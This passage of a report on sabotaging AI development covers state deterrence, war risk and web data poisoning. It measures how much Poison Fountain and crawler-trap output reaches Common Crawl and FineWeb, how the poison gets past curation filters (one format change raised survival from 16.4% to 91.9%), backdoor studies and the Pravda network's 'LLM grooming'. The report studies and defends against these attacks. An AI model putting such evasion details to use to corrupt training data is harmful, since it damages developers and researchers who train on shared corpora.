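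The sabotage also has to keep working. If a state makes ten attempts and each has an independent 10% chance of escaping sabotage, the chance that at least one escapes is 65%. Each attempt may also be more likely to escape than the last, because the target learns from every attack. Barnett and Scher worry that states could eventually run out of ways to sabotage their rivals as those rivals strengthen their defences.

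*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that attacks on data centres don't stop progress in algorithms and chips. Developers may eventually need far less computing power to train the same model, and could then train it somewhere less conspicuous. The paper concludes that deterrence could slow AI development but probably not halt it permanently.

The war games that MIRI describes had a similar result. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both sides continued developing AI, but more slowly. MIRI's writer had yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped development. He acknowledges that this is a small sample, and players in a game don't risk their own money or lives.

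Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even if a rival kept developing AI, because the rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. MIRI also concedes that cautious leaders might not risk a huge investment even when the average return looked good.

Sabotage can deter a state at a lower success rate if the threat includes punishment beyond the loss of the project. Suppose again that G is ten times K, but that a sabotaged project also brings punishment that harms the state as much as success would have benefited it. The state then gives up when (1 − p)G − pG < K, so the sabotage has to work only 45% of the time. MIRI expects that MAIM would have to rely on such punishment, for example attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and that this would make it much more dangerous.

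### The risk of war

States can also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, in which case their threat to attack American data centres would not be credible.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the threat, because he thinks neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He and two RAND colleagues earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war.

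Better defences could make this worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI to help developers find and fix weaknesses in their software, which might leave missiles as the only threat that still works. A government might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there. They also point out that MAIM can restrain the important states only if all of them understand and believe in it.

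Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence, not from their proposal. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it saw no other way to stop a rival. Clear warnings and limited sabotage would at least give it another option. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a race also makes nuclear war more likely but say they can't determine which risk is greater.

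Some RAND researchers now favour the opposite approach, making AI projects harder to sabotage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while dispersing and protecting their own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to make the AI industry more resilient, without restricting the pace of progress.

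Hendrycks and Khoja treat heavy protection of an AI project as a possible sign of aggression, whereas Mazarr thinks a country that could survive an attack would be less tempted to strike first. Who is right depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would give its owner an advantage. Mazarr expects it to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single advance would be worth a war. If a single advance did give its owner overwhelming power, and the project was well protected, rivals would have to either submit or launch a very large attack.

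### Sabotage that looks like an accident

Sabotage is easiest to hide when training is unpredictable. A large training run can become unstable, or a promising design can perform badly, without anyone interfering. But a developer that mistakes sabotage for bad luck will fix what it thinks went wrong and try again.

As an invented example, suppose that a fifth of large training runs disappoint without sabotage, that sabotage doubles the rate to two-fifths, and that a developer initially sees a 10% chance that a rival is sabotaging its runs. After one disappointing run, the developer should raise its estimate to about 18%. Even after three in a row, it should still think bad luck slightly more likely, so the sabotage would have slowed the project without yet persuading anyone to abandon it.

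Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because the risk of sabotage can deter a state whether or not it would know who was responsible. This is partly right, since a government that expects any bid for dominance to fail doesn't need to know which rival would sabotage it. But it does need to recognise sabotage when it happens and understand what provoked it. Hendrycks and Khoja also want early acts of sabotage to communicate "rising discomfort", which is difficult if the target can't tell which state is behind them.

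A saboteur could privately tell the rival government what it had done and mention a detail that only the culprit would know. This might change the government's mind without a public confrontation, but it would also help the rival repair the weakness and give it someone to punish. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) observe in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that aggressors are deterred only if they think they might get caught. By that reasoning, states may often commit hidden sabotage because it is safe, without deterring one another.

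Secrecy could also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hidden cyberattacks had weakened it. Both sides could then expect to win.

### How a state differs from a loose group

| Condition | A state | A loose group of website owners |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Few governments have the means, so the target can guess who did it | Anyone can take part, often anonymously |
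| Negotiation | Officials can make a demand and agree to terms | Nobody can speak for all the participants |
| Restraint | Leaders can order their agencies to stop | Each owner can stop only her own poison, and archived copies remain |
| Ability to escalate | It can go from spying to war | It can recruit more sites or supply more poison |
| Exposure to retaliation | It risks cyberattacks, sanctions or war | Its members risk lawsuits or prosecution if anyone identifies them |

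A state is in a stronger bargaining position than a website owner in most respects, but it also has more to lose by carrying out its threat. Developers mainly doubt a website owner's ability to hurt them, but with a state they also doubt its willingness, because its more destructive options could provoke equally destructive retaliation.

International law adds to the state's difficulties. Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* explains that the UN Charter presumptively forbids states from threatening or using force, except with consent, with Security Council authorisation or in self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage as self-defence against a state seeking total dominance. Other governments might not accept that justification if the supposed aggressor was only training a model.

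Assurance is also harder between states than between website owners and developers. A developer that respects an owner's notice has no reason to fear that the owner will build a better model while it holds back, but a state that stops its AI project does, because the rival that threatened it may be running its own. The state therefore needs to know both that the sabotage will end and that the rival has stopped too. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully, so a bargain between states would depend on inspections that each side could trust.

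## Common Crawl and FineWeb, and how much poison got in

Poisoned web pages reach training data only if a crawler stores them and a curation pipeline keeps them, whereas a government with a spy inside an AI company could add poison directly. AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect, but anyone can search the public archive and corpora that many developers use. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues searched these for the output of Poison Fountain and several crawler traps, tracing it from the websites that served it to a finished training corpus. They found very little.

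### The archive and the corpus

Common Crawl is an American nonprofit that crawls the web and gives away the results. The entrepreneur Gil Elbaz started it in 2007 for researchers who couldn't afford to crawl the web themselves. According to Common Crawl, it has about 18 staff and gets most of its money from Elbaz's family foundation. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, and the whole archive exceeds 10 petabytes. The August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

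The Mozilla Foundation (2024) called Common Crawl one of the most important sources of training data for generative AI. Its study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of it. More than 80% of the training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from Common Crawl.

Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt. It prioritizes pages close to the well-connected core of the web, as measured by links between sites. It also returns more often to pages that change frequently (Common Crawl, 2026). A trap or poison service should therefore attract the crawler by offering new text at every visit, but a site with few links from other sites should not.

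Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, built the FineWeb corpus from Common Crawl and released it in 2024. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes it as 15 trillion tokens of text from 96 crawls. According to the *FineWeb Datasheet*, the company wanted to make training large language models more accessible. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* notes that the pretraining data for leading open models such as Llama 3 was not public, so outsiders can't search that data for poison.

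Hugging Face chose FineWeb's filters by training models on differently prepared text and comparing the results. This method favours filters that improve models on ordinary web text, and gives no particular reason to expect them to catch a fluent page that someone has deliberately made false.

### What Poison Fountain serves

In August 2026 Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, of which 1,003 were code and 968 were text. The rest were mixed or unreadable. Three researchers checked a random sample of 322 by hand, with almost perfect agreement. They counted a response as defective if it used a programming function that doesn't exist, misused a real one, stated a false fact or contained broken logic.

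| Result of the audit | Code | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Documents checked | 164 | 158 |
| Documents with at least one defect | 66.5% | 69.6% |
| Documents with broken logic | 56.7% | 62.7% |

Of the code documents, 57.9% misused a real function, and 41.8% of the text documents stated a fabricated fact. One program was supposed to write out a value if there was one and a blank if there wasn't, but did the reverse. A news report described a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist.

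The researchers found no defect in nearly a third of the documents, so training on those would presumably do a developer little harm. The audit covered only Poison Fountain's output, and real code on the web has bugs too, so a poisoned file may do less extra harm than the 66.5% suggests. Still, more than half of the code had faulty basic logic, which would be remarkable for code that people wrote to use.

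Zhang and colleagues also asked six language models to do the same audit. Three reported about the same overall defect rate as the people did but flagged different documents. They were especially likely to overlook misused functions, which often require reading the whole program. This counts against using a cheap model as a filter. But the six included GPT-5.4-mini and other small or older models, and a stronger model might do better at a higher cost.

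### How much Common Crawl stored

To find out whether crawlers had picked up any of this material, Zhang and colleagues looked for websites that Reddit users had named as serving it. They started with 173 candidates and discarded news links, code repositories and other irrelevant addresses, which left eight sites. They then downloaded every page that Common Crawl had stored from each site and checked its content, since an archived page from a poisoner's website may be ordinary.

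Three of the sites had tool output in the six crawls from January to June 2026. A capture is one stored copy of a page, so the same text can account for several captures.

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's homemade trap | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain feed | 14 | 14 |
| Five other sites | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

Common Crawl reports that the six crawls contained about 12.8 billion pages. The captures therefore make up one page in 18 million, and those from Poison Fountain about one in 900 million.

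The tools' developers run all three of these sites. The sample included only one independent Poison Fountain deployment, and Common Crawl had no record of it. Of the other four sites without tool output, one blocked AI crawlers, another returned only "too many requests" errors, and a third needed a browser to display its text.

Zhang and colleagues counted Iocaine separately. Common Crawl held 4,353 distinct documents from two hosts run by Iocaine's developer, nearly eight times as many as from the three sites together. The researchers left these documents out of the total because nobody had disclosed the two hosts in the Reddit posts they studied. This makes little difference to the danger, because curation removes nearly all of Iocaine's pages.

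These figures are minimums, because a website that serves Poison Fountain's output without disclosing it would not be among the eight. The search would also miss false claims planted in other people's comment sections, the method Graf and colleagues studied.

Searching the archive for the poison itself doesn't work either. Each defect the auditors confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 documents. The phrases and names that recurred were genuine material the service had reused. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect invented names in code by checking each name against a list from real programs, but the method wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine names.

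Even a large undercount would leave the poisoned share small. If a thousand undisclosed sites had each contributed as many documents as Poison Fountain's own feed, they would still make up only about one page in 900,000.

The captures also suggest that these tools are poor deterrents. Poison Fountain's feed and the Nepenthes maze were both open to crawlers that obey robots.txt, so in the decision model such captures raise q0, the risk a developer faces even if it complies.

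Nobody can easily remove the material from Common Crawl, because it doesn't alter its archive files once it has written them. A company that builds a corpus from the archive can leave a site out. Hugging Face has removed some domains from FineWeb, but it keeps the previous versions available.

### One page in FineWeb

A page in the archive still has to pass curation before a developer trains on it. FineWeb's latest crawls date from June 2025, so it can't contain any output from Poison Fountain, which appeared that December. Of the three sites, only the Nepenthes maze was in Common Crawl early enough to be included in FineWeb, with 53 captures in four crawls.

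Zhang and colleagues searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from two of those crawls. Up to 36 of the maze's pages could have been among them, but the search found one. Its text pits the Red Sox against the Dutch and then adds "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". FineWeb's language filter had classified the text as English with high confidence. The time recorded for the page matches Common Crawl's capture to the second, which leaves little doubt about where it came from.

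When the researchers ran archived maze pages through a copy of FineWeb's pipeline, 3.0% survived. The crawl in question held 34 captures, so at that rate about one page would be expected to get through, which matches the one page found. The 17 captures in the two crawls they didn't search would add about half a page to the expected count.

Based on a rough forecast from the same tests, processing the crawls from the first half of 2026 for FineWeb would add about 15 pages from the maze and 38 from the blogger's trap. The trap's pages survived much more often, at 69.1%. Only four of Poison Fountain's 14 captures were text, and the chance that at least one would survive is a little over 40%. The total would be around 50 pages, nearly all nonsense, in what would probably be more than a billion documents.

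### What the filters let through

Zhang and colleagues tested Poison Fountain's output on copies of four public curation pipelines. One prepared code for the StarCoder2 models. The other three prepared text for FineWeb, DCLM and C4, a corpus Google built from a single crawl in 2019.

The code pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of 2,000 files taken directly from public GitHub repositories. Filtering barely lowered the share of audited files that were defective, from 66.5% to 65.2%.

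The pipeline removes near-copies, automatically generated files and files that don't look like normal code. But Poison Fountain's code looks normal, since 99.7% of it is syntactically valid. Checking whether each program's libraries exist wouldn't have helped either, because the researchers' software couldn't find 3.0% of the libraries in Poison Fountain, compared with 10.0% in The Stack, a corpus of real code.

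This result assumes that the faulty code reaches public repositories, because StarCoder2's developers collected code from there and not from web pages. Zhang and colleagues mention a tool that uploads such code automatically, but they didn't measure how much of it has reached those repositories. If nobody has uploaded any, the 93.6% describes a weakness that saboteurs haven't yet exploited.

For text, the results varied widely between pipelines:

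| Source of the text | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes | 5.6–6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

The FineWeb and C4 pipelines kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of real web pages, mainly because most real pages aren't in English and all three pipelines discard those. Of the real pages that passed the language filter, FineWeb's pipeline kept 33.2% and C4's kept 46.8%. FineWeb's filters therefore removed the poison more often than they removed ordinary English pages.

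A single rule about the form of the words accounted for 97.2% of FineWeb's removals of Poison Fountain text, and none of the text was removed for being false. Most of the poison imitates technical documentation, and genuine documentation breaks that rule even more often. When Zhang and colleagues tested manuals from seven open-source software projects, FineWeb's pipeline kept 0.3% of them, compared with 1.6% of the poison written in the same style. A developer that relaxed the rule to keep more real manuals would also let in more of the poison.

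DCLM's 0.1% pass rate partly reflects how much its pipeline discards. It kept only 1.2% of documents from FineWeb, which had already been curated once. The pipeline's last stage is a classifier trained to recognise high-quality pages. When the researchers ran that classifier alone, it approved 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text and only 11.2% of real English pages. DCLM's earlier rules, rather than this classifier, therefore stopped the poison.

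These failures also occur with poison other than Poison Fountain. Zhang and colleagues also tested three sets of poison from published research, including film reviews with a backdoor and tampered programming examples. The survival rates of the poisoned documents and their clean originals never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned versions survived more often.

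### Why so little poison is unlikely to do harm

The 14 documents from Poison Fountain are far fewer than the 250 that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, and unlike those, they share no trigger. *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a newer experiment whose backdoors survived later training on clean data, but that experiment also used a shared trigger, which appeared in 0.1% of the pretraining text.

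Poison Fountain is also badly suited to teaching a model a particular falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu used at least 500 statements of each false fact to mislead their models, whereas the service generates each error only once. This variety makes its output hard to trace and hard to remove as duplicates, but it also prevents the errors from reinforcing one another. The service could therefore only degrade a model generally, and one page in 900 million is far too little to do that.

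The small numbers are reassuring about the campaign's first six months, but they are small mostly because the crawler collected little of the poison. If saboteurs got a million of Poison Fountain's programs into public repositories, StarCoder2's pipeline would keep about 936,000 of them at the measured survival rate. Errors that are harmless in a handful of files could then matter, particularly in a programming language with little other code.

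Large AI companies may be better protected than this suggests, because Zhang and colleagues tested only public pipelines, not companies' private ones. A company with enough money can run the code it collects or check where it came from. But it may also have collected more poison. Common Crawl stores a sample of the web and obeys robots.txt, so a company whose crawler ignores the file will visit pages that Common Crawl does not, including those that owners have set up to punish crawlers that do this.

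People who rely on the public pipelines also inherit their weaknesses. FineWeb2, a successor to FineWeb, uses one adjustable recipe to produce corpora in more than a thousand languages. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of the Slovak corpus, reports that FineWeb2's creators couldn't test every language and asked users to review the filtering for the languages they cared about. The creators applied an extra filter against text in closely related languages only where they had measured contamination above 10%, and Slovak didn't get it. Finding a wrong number in a fluent technical manual takes expertise and much more time than recognising a page in the wrong language, which any Slovak speaker can do.

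## Who pays when shared training data can no longer be trusted

Corpus integrity is the degree to which users can trust that a corpus's content is what it appears to be. Even a few poisoned pages can lower it, because users who can't find those pages have less reason to trust the rest. Everyone who trains on Common Crawl or FineWeb faces this problem, but a company with plenty of its own data can use that instead. A university group usually has nothing comparable.

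### How the contest could escalate

The contest between saboteurs and developers could escalate in four steps:

1. Developers respond to poison with stricter filters and lists of approved sources.
2. Saboteurs make their poison look more like good data.
3. Website owners find that neither notices nor poison keep crawlers away, so they close their sites to all of them.
4. Developers replace the open web with licensed data, private data or synthetic data, which AI models generate.

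All of these things have begun to happen, but there is much less evidence that each step causes the next.

| Step | Documented | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter filters | One developer removed known propaganda sites, and six picture collections added hash checks | Large developers accept only approved sources because of poison |
| Better disguises | Poison Fountain serves fluent text and working syntax | Saboteurs redesign their poison each time a filter catches it |
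| Closed sites | Hundreds of news sites shut out even a nonprofit archive | Owners close their sites because of poisoning |
| Other data | Developers buy licences | Developers buy them because they fear poison |

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) gives an example of stricter filtering. The language model's developers removed websites under EU sanctions from its Russian-language data to keep it from learning state propaganda. Blocking known bad sources is much less strict than accepting only approved ones, though, and there is no public evidence that poisoned data has led a large developer to do that.

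Some poisoned text may be easy to disguise. When Zhang and colleagues made one trivial change to the format of crawler-trap text, the share that survived curation rose from 16.4% to 91.9%. But disguising poisoned text can also make it less effective. Graf and colleagues planted claims about companies in several formats, some of which labelled the question and answer. Before instruction tuning, the unlabelled claims shifted their largest model's preferences by 18.2 percentage points, about as much as the labelled ones. After tuning, the unlabelled claims had no effect, while the labelled ones still shifted its preferences by a little over two points.

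Synthetic data only partly solves the problem, because a model that rewrites false web pages repeats many of their claims. Licensed data is safer, but so far developers have licensed data mostly because of lawsuits.

### An invented example of who loses

Suppose a shared corpus is worth 100, in arbitrary units, to everyone who trains on it, and poison lowers its value to 60. A large developer has a private substitute worth 90, and a university group has one worth 20. Each uses whichever source is better, so someone with a substitute worth S loses

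100 − max(60, S).

The developer switches to its private data and loses 10. The university group keeps using the damaged corpus and loses 40. The gap between them depends on how bad the corpus gets:

| Value of the shared corpus after poisoning | Large developer loses | University group loses |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 5 |
| 80 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 | 10 | 40 |
| 0 | 10 | 80 |

A small amount of poison harms the developer and the university group equally. But the developer's loss stops at 10, because it can switch to a substitute, and any further poison harms only people without a good one. This is unfair, and it also weakens deterrence. If the developer gains more than 10 by ignoring website owners' wishes, no amount of poison in the shared corpus will change its mind, provided that it notices the damage in time to switch. The university group may never have ignored anyone's wishes, in which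 case it has no concession to make.

Developers of open models are also easier to attack. Graf and colleagues note that the creators of Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb publish their sources and filtering tools, and that a saboteur could use these to refine her poison. Nobody has yet measured how much this would help her, they add. Poison can saturate smaller languages more easily, and developers of models for those languages have fewer other sources to turn to.

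The best reply is that large developers also lose fresh data. A private collection worth 90 today will go out of date, and if its value falls to 70 in a few years, the developer's loss rises to 30. A developer may also want to train on private and shared data together, in which case neither can fully replace the other. The units also measure usefulness rather than money, and a slightly worse model could cost a company with a billion users far more than a ruined project costs a university.

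This reply shows that large developers have something to fear, but they also have more ways to get new text. They can buy it, and some can collect it through their other business. Willison (2026), a software developer, thought that Google put other companies' models at a disadvantage by using one crawler for both search and training. Google now honours website owners' requests not to train on their content, but it still visits most of the web for its search engine. A university has no search engine to offer website owners in return for access.

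### How far the web has closed

The *Consent in Crisis* audit (2024) recorded the first wave of websites closing to AI crawlers. As *terms.txt* summarises it, robots.txt rules against these crawlers were almost nonexistent in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of the tokens in the corpora the audit studied, and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4. According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), the audit covered 14,000 websites and found that the sites' stated policies often didn't match what they enforced.

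*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) gives more recent figures for the million most popular websites, collected in August and September 2025. It found that 10.6% completely barred OpenAI's GPTBot, 9.1% barred Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and 8.9% refused to let Google train on their pages. Only 6.0% barred Perplexity's crawler, perhaps because owners hope that AI search will send them readers. These percentages count sites while the audit counted tokens, so comparing them can't show how much restrictions grew between the two studies.

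Websites are restricting some crawlers more than others. *terms.txt* notes that site owners name GPTBot more often than any other AI crawler, both when they forbid access and when they explicitly allow it. Some news sites bar every popular AI crawler except one whose operator has a licence. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Reuters and Time had begun to block AI bots by default and admit only those on an approved list. Under this policy, a researcher's new crawler may need permission before fetching any pages, whereas previously it could fetch any that robots.txt didn't forbid.

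The best-known bystander is the Internet Archive, an American nonprofit whose Wayback Machine lets anyone look up old versions of web pages. It saved its trillionth page in October 2025. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, counted 241 news sites that barred at least one of its crawlers in January 2026 and 382 in May. Of the 382, 342 were local and 93% were American. heise's *Fighting AI training* names El País and Le Monde among the European papers that have done the same.

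The increase is partly due to Deck and Tameez checking more websites in May and searching for more of the Archive's crawlers. The total also overstates the number of separate decisions, since about 80% of the sites in January belonged to a single company, USA Today Co.

Publishers say they worry that AI companies will take their articles from the Internet Archive instead of from their own sites, but none has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that this has happened. The Archive limits how fast anyone can download pages and watches for scraping, according to its *Publishers blocking the Wayback Machine*. It is a small organisation, with an annual income of about $27 million according to *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026).

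Much of the harm falls on people who have nothing to do with AI. Fines Schlumberger cites a Pew study in which 38% of web pages from 2013 had disappeared about ten years later, so an archive often holds the only copy. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in an area of New York State with little local news, relies on the Internet Archive for articles from papers that have closed. Publishers lose something too. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, recalls that a senior researcher at The New York Times, which blocks the Archive, thanked him because the Archive had documents the newsroom no longer kept.

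### What made websites close

Poisoning explains very little of this closure. The restrictions that the 2024 audit counted were in place nine months before Nepenthes came out and 20 months before Poison Fountain. Nightshade was available by then, but it works only on images. A website owner also has no obvious reason to block crawlers because another site is serving them poisoned data.

Copyright is a better explanation for news sites. A spokesperson for The New York Times, quoted in Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*, objected that the Wayback Machine gave AI companies and others "unfettered access" to Times articles without authorisation. The Times is suing OpenAI, so it has an interest in blocking every route to its work. But fear of AI may not be its only motive. Fines Schlumberger notes that the Times had already blocked one of the Archive's crawlers in 2021, a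 year before ChatGPT came out.

For other sites, the main problem is traffic. The review site Trusted Reviews gets about 200,000 visits a day from AI bots and crashed in August 2025 when they made 1.6 million in one day, according to PPC Land's *UK publishers bill AI scrapers 500 per article using county courts*. Bandwidth use at Wikimedia Commons, which stores pictures and other media for Wikipedia, has risen 50% since January 2024, mostly because of AI crawlers. Bots account for 35% of the Wikimedia Foundation's page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic, because people mostly read popular pages, which nearby servers store copies of, while bots also fetch obscure pages from the central servers. Wikimedia gives its content away under free licences, so the strain has little to do with payment for copying.

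Publishers may also lose income, because people who get an answer from a chatbot may never visit the page it came from. In an EFF article that Techdirt republished in June 2026, Tori Noble says publishers fear losing both advertising revenue and licence fees. She considers many of these fears understandable but objects to closing the web in response.

Nobody can measure how much each cause contributes from robots.txt alone, because a line that forbids GPTBot looks the same whatever the owner's reason for adding it. A survey of owners who recently changed their files would be more informative. It might also show that closure sometimes leads to poisoning, rather than the reverse, as it did with Nepenthes, which its developer built to enforce rules that crawlers were ignoring.

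### The Pravda network

Propagandists, like artists and angry website owners, put false pages where AI developers may collect them. In February 2024 VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign influence online, exposed a network of pro-Russian sites now known as the Pravda network. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network had about 150 sites, which republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, almost 10,000 a day.

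The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than human readers. It called the tactic "LLM grooming". The next month NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

Many people took this as proof that Russia had poisoned training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) makes that claim in its headline, but the NewsGuard statement it quotes is about chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning what they find when they search.

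*LLMs grooming or data voids?* challenged the 33% figure, arguing that NewsGuard used obscure questions, didn't publish all of them, and counted some answers that had warned users about a claim as if they had repeated it. In April 2025, the researchers ran their own test with 13 questions, asking ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those answers used the citation to support a falsehood.

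The team attributed the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 citations of Pravda came from the 320 answers to narrow questions, such as those about detailed stories of biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. None came from the 96 answers to three questions about well-known false claims that reputable media had debunked.

This is good evidence that chatbots rarely repeated the network's claims on well-covered subjects. It is weaker evidence against grooming, because someone who wants to influence chatbots can invent a detail and be the only source on it, as the BBC journalist did with a hot-dog championship. The team acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose, and that their small study can't rule out other explanations, such as chatbots making things up.

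The evidence supports the view that Pravda pages sometimes filled gaps in live search, but neither study shows whether the network also changed any model's training. The citations came from live search, and an uncited falsehood could have come from either search or training. A better test would be to switch search off and compare models trained before and after the network published a particular claim.

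### Why motives are hard to read

The Pravda sites were fairly easy to recognise once investigators had linked them, but other false or slanted pages reveal less about who made them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website, presented as an American think tank's, that published more than half a million words in nine days. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher who investigated it, says an advertising firm created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. Anyone who found one of the site's reports in a corpus could have taken it for research, marketing or propaganda.

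Lawfare distinguishes deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems from cases where propaganda written for people spreads so widely that chatbots pick it up by accident. The same page can influence both people and chatbots, and its text doesn't show which effect its author wanted.

Much bad data comes from people who mean no harm. They publish code and articles that chatbots wrote, often without labelling them, and some contain fluent mistakes like those Poison Fountain makes on purpose. *Market Design for AI* predicts that this text will gradually harm models even if every item is accurate. As models improve, people rely on them more when they write, so their work becomes more alike and developers learn less from it. In the paper's model, this happens even if developers keep getting new work from people, because AI has influenced that work too. This is a theoretical result, and AI models have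 kept improving so far.

A developer can filter out a false page without knowing why it exists, but needs to know the reason when deciding whether to give in to a threat. Suppose a developer finds 1,000 faulty programs in its training data, of which 20 came from owners who want crawlers to obey robots.txt. The rest came from chatbots, careless programmers and saboteurs with no demands. Obeying every robots.txt file would remove at most 20 of the faulty programs, and the developer can't tell which ones. Other people's bad data therefore weakens an owner's threat, because the developer can't tell which part of the harm she could end.

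### What could restore trust

Each of the proposed remedies stops only some kinds of bad data, and most also keep out some people who have done nothing wrong.

| Remedy | What it catches | What it costs | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance | Forged pages and altered copies | Software and secure keys for every publisher | Anonymous writers, and old sites that nobody maintains |
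| Content hashes | Changes since somebody recorded the file | Very little | Owners who make harmless corrections |
| Delayed snapshots | Vandalism that somebody soon corrects | Up-to-date information | New websites and breaking news |
| Running code | Programs that crash or fail a test | Isolated computers and reliable tests | Programmers whose code needs unusual equipment |
| Lists of poisoned sites | Poisoners who disclose it or get caught | Regular updates and a way to appeal | Authors of genuine pages on listed sites |
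| Negotiated access | Poison from people who agree to stop | Fees and lawyers | Small publishers, and developers that can't pay |

With signed provenance, a publisher attaches a cryptographic signature to each page, so anyone with a copy can check who published it and whether it has changed. Signatures could expose a fake article published under a newspaper's name. But a website owner can sign her own false code. Users still have to decide whom to trust, much as file sharers had to trust whoever posted a hash.

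Graf and colleagues suggest a simpler way to use provenance, by giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. This would catch many planted comments, but it would also penalise forums where strangers help one another with programming. They also suggest having the extraction software remove comments or filter them separately from the main page, which would preserve more useful text. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments in their sample, so every AI developer would benefit if its default settings made automated posting harder.

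Content hashes don't help when a page was bad from the start. Delaying snapshots can help if somebody corrects the page during the delay. That works for Wikipedia, which has many editors, but nobody corrects a poisoned page on its owner's site. Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating new comments as risky. Developers then lose recent information, which is also what large developers would miss most if websites closed.

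If each program takes ten seconds, running 100 million of them takes about 278,000 processor-hours. At an assumed price of five cents an hour, that costs about $14,000, which many university groups could afford. Installing the libraries that each program needs is harder, and so is knowing what the program should do. The Poison Fountain program that miscalculated the view from a satellite would crash, which would reveal the fault. The one that wrote a blank whenever there was a value to report would run without an error, so only a test of its output would catch it.

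Lists of poisoned sites work best when saboteurs cooperate. An owner who only wants crawlers to obey her notice has a good reason to list her site publicly, because universities could then avoid her poison. A saboteur who wants to damage every model has no reason to list her site, so developers would have to identify it themselves.

*SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a blocklist of known propaganda outlets can miss. Trained reviewers examined 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported Russian propaganda. The blocklist missed most of the marked results because mainstream sites had published similar material. The best language model did better, with an F1 score of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score falls when a detector misses propaganda or flags innocent pages. The study covered search results, but a developer that blocked only known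 propaganda sites would also miss similar material in a training corpus.

Negotiated access addresses the underlying dispute. A publisher that gets paid has no reason to poison its licensee's data, and the licensee knows whom to hold responsible if it does. But according to the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*, a publisher that negotiates alone is in a weak position against a much richer AI company, and OpenAI seemed to be signing one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. *Market Design for AI* proposes an intermediary that bargains for many creators together and pays each according to what their work contributes. This proposal is only a starting point, because it assumes that the intermediary has full information and always acts in the creators' interests.

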